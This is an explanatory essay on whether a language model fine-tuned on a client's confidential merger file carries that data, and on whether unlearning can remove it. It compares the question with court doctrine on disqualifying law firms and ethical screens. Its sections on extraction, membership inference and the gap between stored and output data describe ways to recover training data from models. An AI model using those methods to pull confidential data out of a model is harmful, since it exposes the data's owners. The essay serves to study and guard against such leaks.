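# When training on confidential data taints a model, and whether unlearning can cure it

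## What it means for a model to carry confidential data

A language model trained on confidential data may retain some of it. Confidential data, such as client files, trade secrets or medical records, is information that its owner is entitled to keep from certain people or uses. Organizations now routinely train models on such data, and eventually one will want to use its model where the data must not go. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem when a lawyer who holds one client's secrets joins the firm on the other side. They treat every colleague at the new firm as knowing what that lawyer knows, though some courts make an exception if the firm screens the lawyer from the case.

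In a hypothetical case, a law firm advises client A on buying a rival company. The merger file is thousands of pages long and mostly dull, but it includes the highest price A's board would have paid, $340 million, which A never made public. It also includes a memo in which A's lawyers conceded that the merged company would probably breach the rival's supply contract with B, and months of emails that together show that A refuses every compromise until the week before a deadline and then gives way. The firm trains a language model on the file to help with later deals. B then hires the firm to sue A over the supply contract, and the lawyers on that case want to use the model. By then, everyone who worked on the merger has left and the documents have gone back to A, so the model is the only thing left at the firm that was exposed to the file.

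The model is tainted because somebody trained it on confidential data and nobody has shown that it is free of the data. Taint describes the evidence, so even a model that retains nothing of the data can be tainted. Whether the firm can remove the taint depends on what "free of the data" means, which is less obvious than it sounds.

### Weights and files

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A decoding procedure then picks one, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The model's probability for a whole passage *y* after a prompt *x* is the product of its probabilities for the single tokens:

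$$p(y \mid x)=\prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

These probabilities come from the weights, a fixed collection of numbers (about 70 billion of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B). During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the token that came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining does this on an enormous, general body of text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, specialized set. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) notes that the fine-tuning set often consists of private material such as medical records or internal company documents.

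Each pass over the merger file therefore changes many weights slightly, on top of the changes made by all the other documents. No particular block of weights is the memo. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) contrasts this with a text file on a computer, where one can point to the ones and zeros that make it up. Even a model's developers typically cannot say which pieces of information it retains, or where.

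*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that a model can contain documents, not only abstract patterns, and this seems right. A sufficiently detailed pattern is a copy, and a model that can produce a long text word for word must encode that text somehow.

The merger file may also be stored outside the model as ordinary data. The firm may have loaded it into a searchable store, from which the software fetches passages and adds them to the prompt. A lawyer may have pasted the memo into a prompt, or the application may keep a saved memory of earlier conversations. An administrator can delete the data from all these places, but must check them one by one. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists search indexes, caches, long-term memories and the states of connected tools among the places where the same information can survive.

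Deleting the merger file from the server after fine-tuning does not change the model's weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that there is no clean way to find and delete one training example inside a model. A developer can instead remove the example from the dataset and train a new model.

The firm's chatbot may quote the memo because someone forgot to remove it from the retrieval index, even if the model's weights contain none of it. An output filter may also stop the chatbot from quoting a memo that the model would otherwise reproduce.

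### Three senses of "carries"

When A objects that the model still carries its data, A might mean that somebody can get the model to output that data. This is easiest to demonstrate when B's lawyer types the opening lines of the memo and the model continues it word for word. In an extreme case described by Lemley and Cooper, Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening. When they ran a similar procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, the model invented plausible text instead. But that text named the book's hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. Similarly, a model that cannot recite A's memo might still produce the one fact in it that B wants.

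A model might also be said to carry a confidential file if its weights hold information about the file, whether or not the model ever outputs it. Several experiments show that the weights hold much more of this information than a model will readily output.

- Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gives to the passages of *The Da Vinci Code*. Passages covering 68.5% of the book scored higher than anything in a later book by the same author that the model had never seen. Only 12.3% of the book would come out, word for word, within 100,000 attempts. The least probable passages in the larger group would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.
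- Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put some 1,700 factual questions to three models, drew 1,000 answers to each, and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to pick out correct answers. For 9% of the questions the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in the 1,000 tries.
- Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that GPT-4o reproduced no more than 26 consecutive words of their test books, until further fine-tuning on other books brought out long verbatim stretches.

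These results concern famous novels and public facts, which may appear many times in a model's pretraining data, so the percentages don't apply to a merger file. But the gap between what a model has stored and what it outputs when asked does carry over to confidential data.

Finally, A might mean that its data shaped the model, whatever the model now contains. In the weakest form, this is true of any document used in training, since the weights would have been at least slightly different without it. In the stronger form, which ought to worry A, the trained model can yield information that the training data never state. Bogen and colleagues call this latent information. For example, nobody wrote in the emails that A gives way in the last week before a deadline, but a model trained on them could learn this pattern and advise B to hold out.

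*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a stranger example, called subliminal learning. Researchers prompt one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model on those sequences, and it sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too, even though the sequences contain no reference to cats. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular and efficient fine-tuning method. No one has shown that a model can pick up a client's bargaining habits from a file this way. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that searching the training text for secrets will find everything a model can learn from it.

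A model can carry an item from the merger file in one sense but not another. Suppose the model gives the true ceiling price an improbably high score but never states it in ten thousand answers. The weights hold the price, but B's lawyers cannot get it, at least not by asking. The file may also contain a standard clause on governing law that occurs in a thousand other contracts. Training on A's copy changed the weights slightly, as the rest of the training data did, but the weights may retain nothing specific to A.

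A model can also output confidential information that it doesn't carry. A model that never saw the file might infer the $340 million figure from public accounts and the prices of similar deals. Bogen and colleagues likewise point out that a model retrained without a patient's records could still reveal the patient's state of health by combining what it learned from similar people with details the user supplies.

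A's bargaining habits could reach B's lawyers as good advice, even if the model never quotes A's data. Information that stays in the weights now may also come out later, under a better prompt or after more fine-tuning. These risks weaken the argument that only output should count, though it has some merit, since B's lawyers can't exploit what never reaches them.

### Memorization, extraction, membership inference and unlearning

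A model has memorized a training text if its weights encode that particular text. The evidence is that the model assigns the text a higher probability than the text's general predictability can explain. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer lawyers a narrower definition, under which a model has memorized a text only if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Both definitions require distinguishing memorization from skilled prediction, usually by comparison with a matched control, which is a text of the same kind that was certainly not in the training data.

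How likely is the firm's model to have memorized the ceiling price? Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, ran a fairly close analogue. They attached an invented identifier to each of a set of clinical cases and fine-tuned models to give the diagnosis from the case and the identifier together. Then they dropped the case and asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone, so that a model could find the answer reliably only if it had memorized which patient had which disease. (The firm could likewise ask for the ceiling price from nothing but A's matter number.)

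To score the result on each token, they compared the model with a reference model trained in the same way on the other half of the records:

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Whatever both halves of the data teach cancels out. A positive remainder points to something that the model took from its own records.

Across this and their other test sets, memorization grew with longer training, smaller datasets and higher learning rates. Stopping training when performance on held-out data peaked removed much of it. Stopping early helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details in otherwise ordinary text, and a secret price in a merger file is that kind of detail. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) suggests instead that small, specialized datasets may lessen memorization. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues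 provide better evidence on dataset size because they varied one factor at a time, but neither paper treats a small dataset as safe.

Extraction means getting a model to output a memorized training text exactly or almost exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common setup, in which the tester gives the model 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50.

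Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses such tests as an indicator of memorization. This is the use that matters for the merger file, since nobody disputes that the firm trained on it, and the open question is whether the training left a detectable trace.

Unlearning means changing a trained model, without fully retraining it, so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data, called the forget set. People also use the term for methods that only suppress certain outputs. Xu and colleagues distinguish the two because suppression can leave the data's influence in the model, where somebody could recover it.

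### Errors, burden and standard of proof

A test for A's data can give a false positive, finding the data in a model that does not hold them. The firm must then retrain or abandon a useful tool, and B suffers too because its lawyers work more slowly or at greater cost. The test can also give a false negative, missing data that the model does hold. This harms A, because B's lawyers can learn the ceiling price from the model, and no later ruling can make them forget it.

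Researchers weigh these errors differently than A would. According to Cooper and colleagues, the field keeps false positives low, even if that means more false negatives, because it treats overclaiming memorization as the worse mistake. Their own test lets the user fix the false-positive rate in advance but doesn't limit the false-negative rate. That is sensible for proving that a model memorized a novel. But if the firm runs the same test on the merger file, finds nothing, and offers that result to a judge as proof that the model is clean, nobody will have measured the risk of a false negative, which is the error that would hurt A.

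The law handles this kind of uncertainty with two rules. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The standard of proof determines how sure the judge must be before the side with the burden wins. The usual standard in civil cases is "more likely than not", and "clear and convincing evidence" is a considerably higher one.

Suppose the judge thinks it 60% likely that the model is free of A's data. If the firm must prove this, it wins under "more likely than not" and loses under "clear and convincing evidence". If A must prove that the model still carries the data, A loses under both standards. If nobody has run a useful test, the party with the burden of proof loses. One way to make the firm prove its case is a rebuttable presumption, which is a fact that the court assumes until the other side produces enough evidence against it.

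Raising the standard that the firm must meet protects A from false negatives but also keeps more clean models out of use. The burden of proof is a more practical matter, since the firm has the weights, the training records and the means to run tests, and A has none of these.

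## How courts decide that one lawyer's knowledge disqualifies a firm

Suppose one of the lawyers who advised A on the merger moved to another firm, and B then hired that firm to sue A over the supply contract. A could ask the court to disqualify the new firm, or order it off the case. The court would want to know whether the lawyer had learned anything during the merger that could help B, and whether her new colleagues had learned it from her. A would struggle to prove either, so courts infer both from facts that A can prove. They mostly agree about when to infer that the lawyer received relevant secrets, but they disagree about imputation, the rule that every lawyer in a firm is treated as knowing what any one of them knows. They disagree especially about what evidence can rebut it.

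### Inferring that the lawyer received secrets

American courts compare the lawyer's old matter with the new one. Judge Edward Weinfeld, of the federal trial court in New York, set out the test in *TC Theatre Corp. v. Warner Bros. Pictures* (1953). Thomas Turner Cooke had represented the film company Universal in the government's antitrust case against the studios, and now represented a theater company that was suing Universal. Universal asked the court to remove him. Under Weinfeld's test, as quoted in *Fleischer v AAP Inc*, the former client "need show no more than" that the two matters are substantially related. The court then assumes that the client confided relevant information to the lawyer and doesn't ask what it was.

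Weinfeld reasoned that requiring proof would cause the harm the client came to court to prevent. To prove that the merger lawyer knows its ceiling price, A would have to disclose that price in a case against B. A would struggle even without this problem, because a former client has difficulty establishing what is in a lawyer's mind, as the California Court of Appeal noted in *Kirk v. First American Title Insurance Company* (2010).

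The federal appeals court in Chicago refined the test in *Analytica v. NPD Research* (1983). A law firm had arranged a transfer of NPD's stock to an NPD employee, and had received the company's financial data to value the stock. The employee later left and helped start a competitor, Analytica, and the same law firm represented Analytica in an antitrust suit against NPD. Judge Richard Posner held that two matters are substantially related if the lawyer could have obtained confidential information in one that would be relevant in the other, whether or not the lawyer actually did. A screen could not prevent the firm's disqualification, because the whole firm had changed sides, rather than one lawyer moving between firms.

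A would easily meet this test, because lawyers who advise on buying a company read its main contracts, and B's lawsuit is about one of them. Knowledge of A's bargaining habits is a harder case, because it would help anyone who negotiates with A about anything. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states adapt, says in its official comment on former clients that general knowledge of an organization's policies and practices ordinarily doesn't bar a lawyer, but knowledge of specific relevant facts ordinarily does. If general knowledge were enough, a lawyer who had once worked for a large company could hardly ever act against it.

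American courts generally don't let the lawyer argue that she learned nothing useful. The Supreme Court of Canada found this too rigid in *MacDonald Estate v. Martin* (1990). If the earlier matter is sufficiently related, Canadian judges also infer that the lawyer received relevant confidential information, but she may try to persuade them that she didn't. The court warned that this would be difficult.

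English courts require more from the former client. *Conflicts of Duty with former Client*, a summary of the leading English case, quotes Lord Millett as requiring the client to establish that the lawyer possesses his confidential information, and that it "is or may be" relevant to a new matter in which the other client's interests may be adverse to his own. This burden is light because the client only has to show that the information may be relevant.

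A client can sometimes prove that a lawyer received secrets without revealing them. In *Kirk*, the lawyers on one side had a 17-minute call with a prospective consultant. The court accepted that they had told him their theories of the case, their concerns about the other side's tactics and their estimates of the claims' value, though nobody told the court what the theories or estimates were. This worked because the call was short and the people who had made it could describe its subjects. A client who has confided in a lawyer for years would find it much harder to list the subjects they discussed.

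### Inferring that her colleagues share them

Courts infer sharing from an assumption about how lawyers work. The California Supreme Court, which the *Kirk* judges quoted, called it an "everyday reality" that lawyers in a firm share their clients' confidential information. They discuss cases, use the same files and eat lunch together. So evidence that particular lawyers did not work this way ought to count against the inference, but courts differ on whether it does.

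In *MacDonald Estate*, a junior lawyer had worked on Martin's defense and heard many of his confidences. She then joined the firm representing the party suing him. All seven judges of the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the firm should be disqualified, but they split four to three on the reason. Justice Sopinka, writing for the majority, thought it unrealistic to treat every lawyer in a very large firm as knowing what one of them knows. He said a judge should instead infer that colleagues share confidences unless "clear and convincing evidence" shows that the firm has taken all reasonable measures to keep the tainted lawyer from disclosing anything to the colleagues on the case.

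Sopinka also held that a firm can't rely on an undertaking, which is a formal promise to the court, or on a conclusory affidavit, which swears that nobody has disclosed anything but gives no facts that someone could check. A judge can't easily verify what lawyers swear about their own conduct, and a reasonably informed member of the public would want some further guarantee. Sopinka doubted that courts would accept even a real screen until the profession's governing bodies had approved screens and written rules for them. The firm in this case had filed affidavits, but they showed no independently verifiable step towards screening the junior lawyer.

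Justice Cory and two colleagues would have applied an irrebuttable presumption. When a lawyer who has been substantially involved in a live dispute joins the opposing firm, they would presume that the firm's other lawyers know what she knows, whatever evidence the firm offers. Lawyers in a firm meet often and can talk in private, so in their view the public would rightly remain skeptical of any restriction on sharing information.

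The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, chose a different standard in *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998). KPMG's forensic accountants had spent 18 months supporting Prince Jefri, the Sultan of Brunei's youngest brother, in a major lawsuit. The firm learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it for him. The work involved 168 of KPMG's people and earned the firm about £4.6 million. Less than two months after it ended, Brunei's state investment agency hired KPMG to trace money that had left its funds over the years, some of which may have gone to the prince, the agency's former chairman. KPMG conceded that accountants who support clients in lawsuits owe the same duties as lawyers.

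KPMG had set up a thorough barrier. It assigned people to the new project only after they confirmed that they held none of the prince's confidential information. Those in London worked in a restricted-access room in a separate building, and the project had its own file servers. KPMG deleted the electronic records of the prince's lawsuit from its servers, and its solicitors held the paper records. The solicitors also contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince, all of whom confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside their team. The solicitors could not trace another 23, who had left KPMG.

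The Lords banned KPMG from the project anyway. Deleting the files had not changed what the staff remembered. The barrier was ad hoc and within a single department, and both teams drew on a large, rotating staff who were used to working with each other. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) reports that KPMG was "very experienced" with information barriers but could not meet the heavy burden the Lords placed on it.

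Lord Millett held that a court should stop the firm from acting unless it is satisfied that there is no risk of disclosure. The risk must be real rather than fanciful, but it "need not be substantial". The Independent's *Tuesday Law Report* (1999) explains that he rejected the older English test of whether the risk was significant because it exposed clients to an avoidable risk they had never accepted. He also adapted the formula of the Canadian judge, Sopinka, who had required clear and convincing evidence that the firm had taken "all reasonable" measures. Millett required clear and convincing evidence that the measures are "effective". A firm that takes every reasonable measure but still leaves a small, real risk would therefore lose its client in England, though it could keep the client in Canada.

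Three months later, Justice Laddie applied this test in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999). Investors in the Lloyd's insurance market were suing one accounting firm, with help from experts at another, when the two firms announced that they would merge. Only three of the experts who knew the investors' secrets still worked at the second firm, and the documents were no longer in its offices. The experts' firm challenged the investors to describe how a harmful leak could occur. Laddie did not require this, because nobody can predict how a mistake will happen and the investors didn't know who would be working with whom. But he also thought it fanciful to worry about what the experts might let slip at a Christmas party. He allowed the merger on condition that, until the lawsuits ended, the three would neither share premises nor have professional contact with anyone on the other side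 of the dispute.

Laddie also read Lord Millett's objection to ad hoc barriers narrowly. A barrier already built into a firm's structure is more likely to work, but the court must decide whether the particular barrier in the case will work, regardless of when the firm set it up.

A firm can meet the English test. *Confidential Information* (2006) describes a case in which the law firm LeBoeuf Lamb kept its client even though it had advised the other side, in or before 1999, on matters such as powers of attorney and the formation of subsidiaries. The facts, together with several undertakings the firm offered the court, persuaded the judge that no real risk remained. Undertakings can therefore help, though mainly when the circumstances already make a leak unlikely.

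The burden of proof also depends on the relationship between the firm and the person who objects. In a 2020 case about the design of a whisky glass, a law firm settled a claim for one defendant and then acted for another defendant against the same claimant, who objected. Because the claimant had never been the firm's client, the Court of Appeal required it to prove that the barrier did not work, as Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal upholds law firm's Chinese wall* reports.

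### Two American answers

The dispute in *Kirk* began with a 17-minute phone call in which lawyers suing First American, a title insurer, asked Gary Cohen, a former state insurance official, to be their consultant. Cohen declined. More than a year later he joined the San Francisco office of the law firm Sonnenschein, and the following month the three lawyers defending First American joined its Los Angeles and St. Louis offices. The day the plaintiffs objected, Sonnenschein's general counsel screened Cohen from the cases and that night sent the rules to every lawyer, paralegal and secretary. The rules barred Cohen from working on the cases, discussing them, seeing the documents or receiving any of the fees.

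The trial judge disqualified Sonnenschein automatically, and added that the screen had not fully worked. Cohen had billed 3.35 hours to another case for First American that raised a procedural issue also at issue in the screened cases, and he had at first forgotten about it. The judge did not accuse anyone of acting unethically, but he thought the episode showed how easily a lawyer could reveal a secret by accident.

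The Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge. Once the former client shows that a lawyer holds material secrets, the court presumes that the lawyer shared them, but the firm may rebut the presumption with evidence of an effective screen. The firm must satisfy the judge that the lawyer "has not had and will not have any involvement" in the case, and has not communicated with colleagues in a way that supports a reasonable inference of disclosure. The Court of Appeal sent the case back for the trial judge to apply this test. Cohen had since left Sonnenschein, so the judge only had to decide whether the screen had worked while he was there. The court kept one automatic rule from a 1992 California case, under which a lawyer who holds a party's secrets from representing it and then switches sides in the same case disqualifies the whole firm.

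A better screen did not prevent disqualification in a Minnesota case. Susanne Fischer had worked at the firm that represented Jackie Lennartson in a sexual harassment suit against a school district. She took one deposition, and the trial judge found that she had read the entire file to prepare for it. After her firm withdrew from the case, she joined the district's law firm, which had about 140 lawyers. The new firm put her on a different floor from the lawyers on the case, gave them separate secretaries and storage, and put notices about the ethical wall on the files and the cabinet. The lawyers and their assistants swore that they had not discussed the case with her. The trial judge disqualified the firm despite finding no evidence that she had shared anything.

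In 2003, the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed with him in *Lennartson v. Anoka-Hennepin Independent School District No. 11*. Under Minnesota's rule, a firm avoids disqualification if there is no reasonably apparent risk to the former client because the information is unlikely to be significant in the new matter, the screen is adequate, and the firm has given timely notice. The court held that a firm must meet all three conditions. Because Fischer's information was significant, the quality of the screen was irrelevant.

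The intermediate appeals court had thought this reading made no sense, since insignificant information hardly needs a screen. The Supreme Court replied that lawyers must keep insignificant secrets too, and that clients would lose confidence in a profession that left them unguarded. A more practical reason for the screen is that it limits the damage if a prediction that the information won't matter turns out to be wrong.

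Justice Gilbert dissented. He thought the firm had rebutted the presumption, since nobody had challenged the finding that Fischer disclosed nothing, and that the court should then weigh what each side would lose. The school district would lose the lawyers who had defended it for more than three years, shortly before a trial already postponed twice for Lennartson.

### What an acceptable screen requires

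Where a court will consider a screen, it looks for measures that would have prevented a leak. The *Kirk* judges made two of these features essential. The firm must put the screen up when the conflict first arises, without waiting for an order, and it must take actual preventive steps in addition to swearing that nothing passed. Beyond that, they listed typical features for a judge to consider:

- distance between the screened lawyer and the team on the case, preferably in different offices and departments
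- an express ban on discussing the case, with penalties for breaking it
- locked files or restricted electronic access
- no share for the screened lawyer in the profits from the case
- no supervision in either direction between the screened lawyer and the team
- notice to the former client

Courts consider whether the lawyer earns money from the case, because one who earns nothing from it has less reason to help. They also consider who supervises whom, because a junior lawyer may feel obliged to help a boss who is running the case. In 2006 the California Supreme Court refused to let San Francisco's elected City Attorney be screened from his own office, because he was in charge of everyone in it.

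The ABA made screens available to lawyers who move between private firms in February 2009, when it changed its Model Rule 1.10. (Its Formal Opinion 512, of 2024, extends the concern about leaks within a firm to AI tools that learn from what lawyers type into them.) As the *Kirk* opinion sets out, the rule has four main conditions:

- **Timing.** The firm screens the lawyer promptly from any part in the matter.
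- **Fees.** The lawyer gets no part of the fee from that matter, though she may still draw a salary or partnership share fixed by an earlier, independent agreement.
- **Notice.** The firm promptly writes to the former client. The letter describes the screen, states that the firm and the lawyer are complying, mentions that a tribunal may be able to review it, and promises a prompt answer to questions and objections.
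- **Certification.** The screened lawyer and a partner certify their compliance at reasonable intervals if the former client asks in writing, and again when the screen ends.

The notice is useful because it lets the former client, who has a reason to be suspicious, check on the firm. But the client has only the firm's description of the screen, and the certificates come from the people who would have to admit to any leak.

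The model rule binds nobody until a state adopts it, and states often change it when they do. Such rules mainly concern professional discipline. California judges consult them in disqualification cases but are not bound by them. The Minnesota court treated its state's rule as decisive, though Justice Gilbert objected that this gave one side a weapon in a lawsuit.

Massachusetts lets a firm rely on a screen only if neither the lawyer's involvement in the matter nor her information about it was enough to give the new firm's client a "substantial benefit". The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.10* (2015) also requires her to avoid contact with the client and the witnesses. She and the firm must give the former client an affidavit describing the screen, and they must swear in it that she passed on nothing material before the screen went up. If the matter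 isn't already before a tribunal, either side can ask a court to review or supervise the screen.

The official comments to the Massachusetts rule add that a lawyer who doesn't immediately remember details of the old case may still have confidential information about it. She has to search her files and memory carefully before she says that she knows nothing, because lawyers can forget work they did, as Cohen forgot the 3.35 hours.

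New York was among the stricter states until January 2025. Minkoff, Lockhart and Syracuse (2025), in *Attorney Professional Forum*, trace the change. The state's highest court had allowed firms in principle to rebut the presumption of sharing, but in *Kassis v. Teachers' Insurance* it rejected a screen around an associate who had handled depositions and discovery conferences in the same case. Federal judges in New York later became more willing to accept screens, while state judges mostly did not, so a firm could hardly predict whether hiring a junior lawyer would disqualify it. The new rule permits screens for most lawyers who change firms, except in litigation where the lawyer substantially took part in managing the case or continuously had substantial authority to make decisions in it.

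Minkoff and colleagues apply the rule to three lawyers who want to join the opposing firm in their antitrust case. The partner who runs the case would probably disqualify the new firm, even if it screened him. The firm could avoid disqualification by screening an associate who took a couple of depositions of mid-level witnesses, or one who mainly did legal research. By the same reasoning, a New York court would probably have let Fischer's new firm keep its client, since she took only one deposition and managed no part of the case.

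Both states also have a rule for the opposite situation, in which the lawyers who know the secrets leave the firm. In Massachusetts, the firm may then act against the former client, even in a related matter, unless a remaining lawyer has material confidential information. In New York, merely possessing the old files could once disqualify the firm. Since 2025, the firm is disqualified only if a remaining lawyer knows the information or has accessed it. The firm that trained a model on A's merger file is in this situation, and without the model it could probably take B's case.

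Other states still refuse screens for lawyers who move between private firms, though fewer than before. In 2003, the Minnesota court counted 37 states, plus the District of Columbia, where the rules did not provide for screens. Judges in some of these places still considered screens when deciding whether disqualification was fair. By 2010, the *Kirk* judges found 12 states that allowed screens whatever the lawyer's earlier role, and 12 more that allowed them if her role had been small or under similar limits. Florida, Georgia, Texas and Virginia were on the Minnesota court's list of states without screening rules and on neither of the *Kirk* lists. In 2018, California adopted a rule that permits a screen if the lawyer did not substantially participate in the earlier matter.

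| Authority | Who must prove what | Standard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TC Theatre* (US, 1953) | Former client: the old and new matters are substantially related | No special standard | The subjects of the two matters, without the secrets |
| *MacDonald Estate* (Canada, 1990) | Firm: it has taken all reasonable measures against disclosure | Clear and convincing | Verifiable institutional measures; bare undertakings and conclusory affidavits fail |
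| *Bolkiah* (England, 1998) | Former client: the firm holds secrets that may be relevant. Firm: no real risk of disclosure | Clear and convincing; even a small real risk is too much | An effective barrier, preferably an established one |
| *Lennartson* (Minnesota, 2003) | Firm: the secrets are unlikely to matter, the screen is adequate and notice was timely | No reasonably apparent risk | If the secrets are significant, no screen is enough |
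| *Kirk* (California, 2010) | Former client: the lawyer holds material secrets. Firm: the screen works | The judge must be satisfied | Prompt preventive measures, in addition to declarations |
| ABA Model Rule 1.10 (2009) | Firm: it meets the conditions on timing, fees and notice | Compliance with each condition | Written description of the screen, and certificates |
| Massachusetts rule (2015) | Firm: the lawyer could not give its client a substantial benefit, and the screen meets the rule | Reasonable belief that the screen will work, open to court review | Affidavits from the lawyer and the firm |
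| New York rule (2025), in Minkoff and colleagues | Firm: in litigation, the lawyer had no leading role; the screen is prompt and effective | The conditions of the rule | The lawyer's role in the old case, and the screening procedures |

### Should any evidence be enough?

Judges who favor an irrebuttable presumption worry most about leaks that nobody can detect. Lord Hope explained in *Bolkiah* that it may be very difficult to prove afterwards how the information got out, who received it and what harm it did. A leak need not involve a document or a deliberate remark. One of the investors in the Lloyd's case pointed out that his opponents might learn something from an expert's innocent answer or silence. If most leaks leave no trace, a court would usually find "no evidence of sharing", as the one in Minnesota did, whether or not anyone had shared anything.

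Courts also worry about trust. A client who suspects that his lawyer might one day work for the other side has a reason to hold things back, and he can't inspect the screen meant to reassure him. Justice Cory put public confidence in the courts first, though he conceded that clients would suffer inconvenience and worry if they had to find new lawyers, and that mobility may well be important to lawyers.

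Critics reply that automatic disqualification also hurts a client, often one who has done nothing wrong. First American had already spent more than $5.5 million on lawyers' fees in the four class actions, and its lawyers had defended it in 80 such cases around the country. Under an automatic rule, it would have lost those lawyers because of one phone call to Cohen, a lawyer in another office. Such a rule also encourages tactical motions. A litigant who could remove an opponent's lawyers by confiding in one of their future colleagues would have an incentive to confide in many lawyers, although nobody showed that the plaintiffs in *Kirk* had called Cohen for this purpose.

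The older rule, which developed when lawyers rarely changed firms and most firms were small, can also harm lawyers' careers. If one associate's research can disqualify a firm of a thousand lawyers, few firms will hire her. California already accepted screens for former government lawyers, paralegals and expert witnesses, and the *Kirk* judges saw no reason why the same screen in the same firm should work for them and fail for a lawyer from private practice. This is a strong argument that screens can work, but a weaker answer to the claim that a lawyer who ran the case knows more, and could do more damage, than people in those other groups.

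The critics' evidence that screens work is thinner. When the ABA changed its rule, it relied on states that already permitted screens, which reported that properly established ones protect confidentiality. But those states could report only the leaks that somebody had discovered. California judges have also pointed out that a lawyer who betrayed a former client would be risking her career. That risk should deter deliberate betrayal, but it does much less to guard against a careless remark or a forgotten piece of work.

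Because leaks are hard to detect, courts have good reason to give little weight to sworn statements that none occurred. They should still consider a lawyer's distance from the case, locked files and a ban in place from the first day, because these make a leak less likely whether or not anyone would notice it. Sopinka's majority and the *Kirk* judges were right to ask for this kind of evidence. The argument for refusing to hear it is strongest when the lawyer knows the most and the two sides are fighting over the same dispute, because a leak, even if unlikely, could then make the former client lose the case. California and New York draw the line roughly there. Minnesota's rule goes further, and a school district lost its lawyers under it because a colleague of theirs had taken one deposition.

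## Where the comparison between a law firm and a model holds

Bar associations borrowed the language of disqualification when they began to write about client secrets and AI tools. In Formal Opinion 512, the ABA considered "self-learning" tools, which train further on what lawyers type into them. A lawyer might enter one client's secret, and the tool might later reproduce it for a colleague on another matter, who passes it on without knowing where it came from. That colleague may even be someone an ethical wall is supposed to keep from learning the secret. The ABA therefore requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the case, even if only the firm uses the tool. Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* quotes the ABA's reason, which is that the output "could lead directly or indirectly" to disclosure. A standard paragraph in the engagement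 letter is not enough, because the client has to understand what information the lawyer will enter and how others might use it against him.

In *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an opinion that the ABA cites, the Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations had already warned about models that lack ethical walls. Such a model may use information from one client's matter in another client's, which could breach conflict-of-interest rules.

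So the firm in the hypothetical should have asked A before it trained on the merger file. If it didn't, it broke a professional rule, but a judge still wouldn't know whether the model retained anything. The bar associations reasoned from how such tools work without testing any, so their opinions are a good reason to presume a risk but poor evidence of its size.

Later guidance is similar. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* lists the New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2025-6 among a growing number of opinions that warn lawyers about public AI tools. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* would change six conduct rules, including the one on confidentiality. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues that the profession has become too cautious, since the confidentiality rule requires reasonable care, not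 zero risk. It says lawyers may often use a suitably restricted tool without asking the client each time. This is compatible with the ABA's position if the restrictions stop the tool from learning.

### Whether uploading a file already discloses it

A firm that trains a model on its own machines keeps the file within the firm, but a lawyer who pastes the file into a commercial chatbot sends it to another company. In 2026, judges disagreed about whether this alone ends the file's confidentiality.

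In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence, did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors, had used Claude to work out possible defenses, and federal agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy stated that the company trained on what users typed and might disclose it to third parties. If Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers told him, he had waived the privilege "just as if he had shared it with any other third party".

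In *Munir*, a British immigration case, Judge Fiona Lindsley said that uploading a document to a tool like ChatGPT places it "on the internet in the public domain", as quoted in Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. She made an exception for closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot. The barrister Peter Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, replies that nobody had argued the point or given evidence on how the technology works. Copilot also processes documents on outside servers, so the protection comes from a contract that bars Microsoft from keeping them, training on them or letting people read them. Fields argues that disclosure happens when a file reaches a company that is free to do those things, whether or not the company later trains on it.

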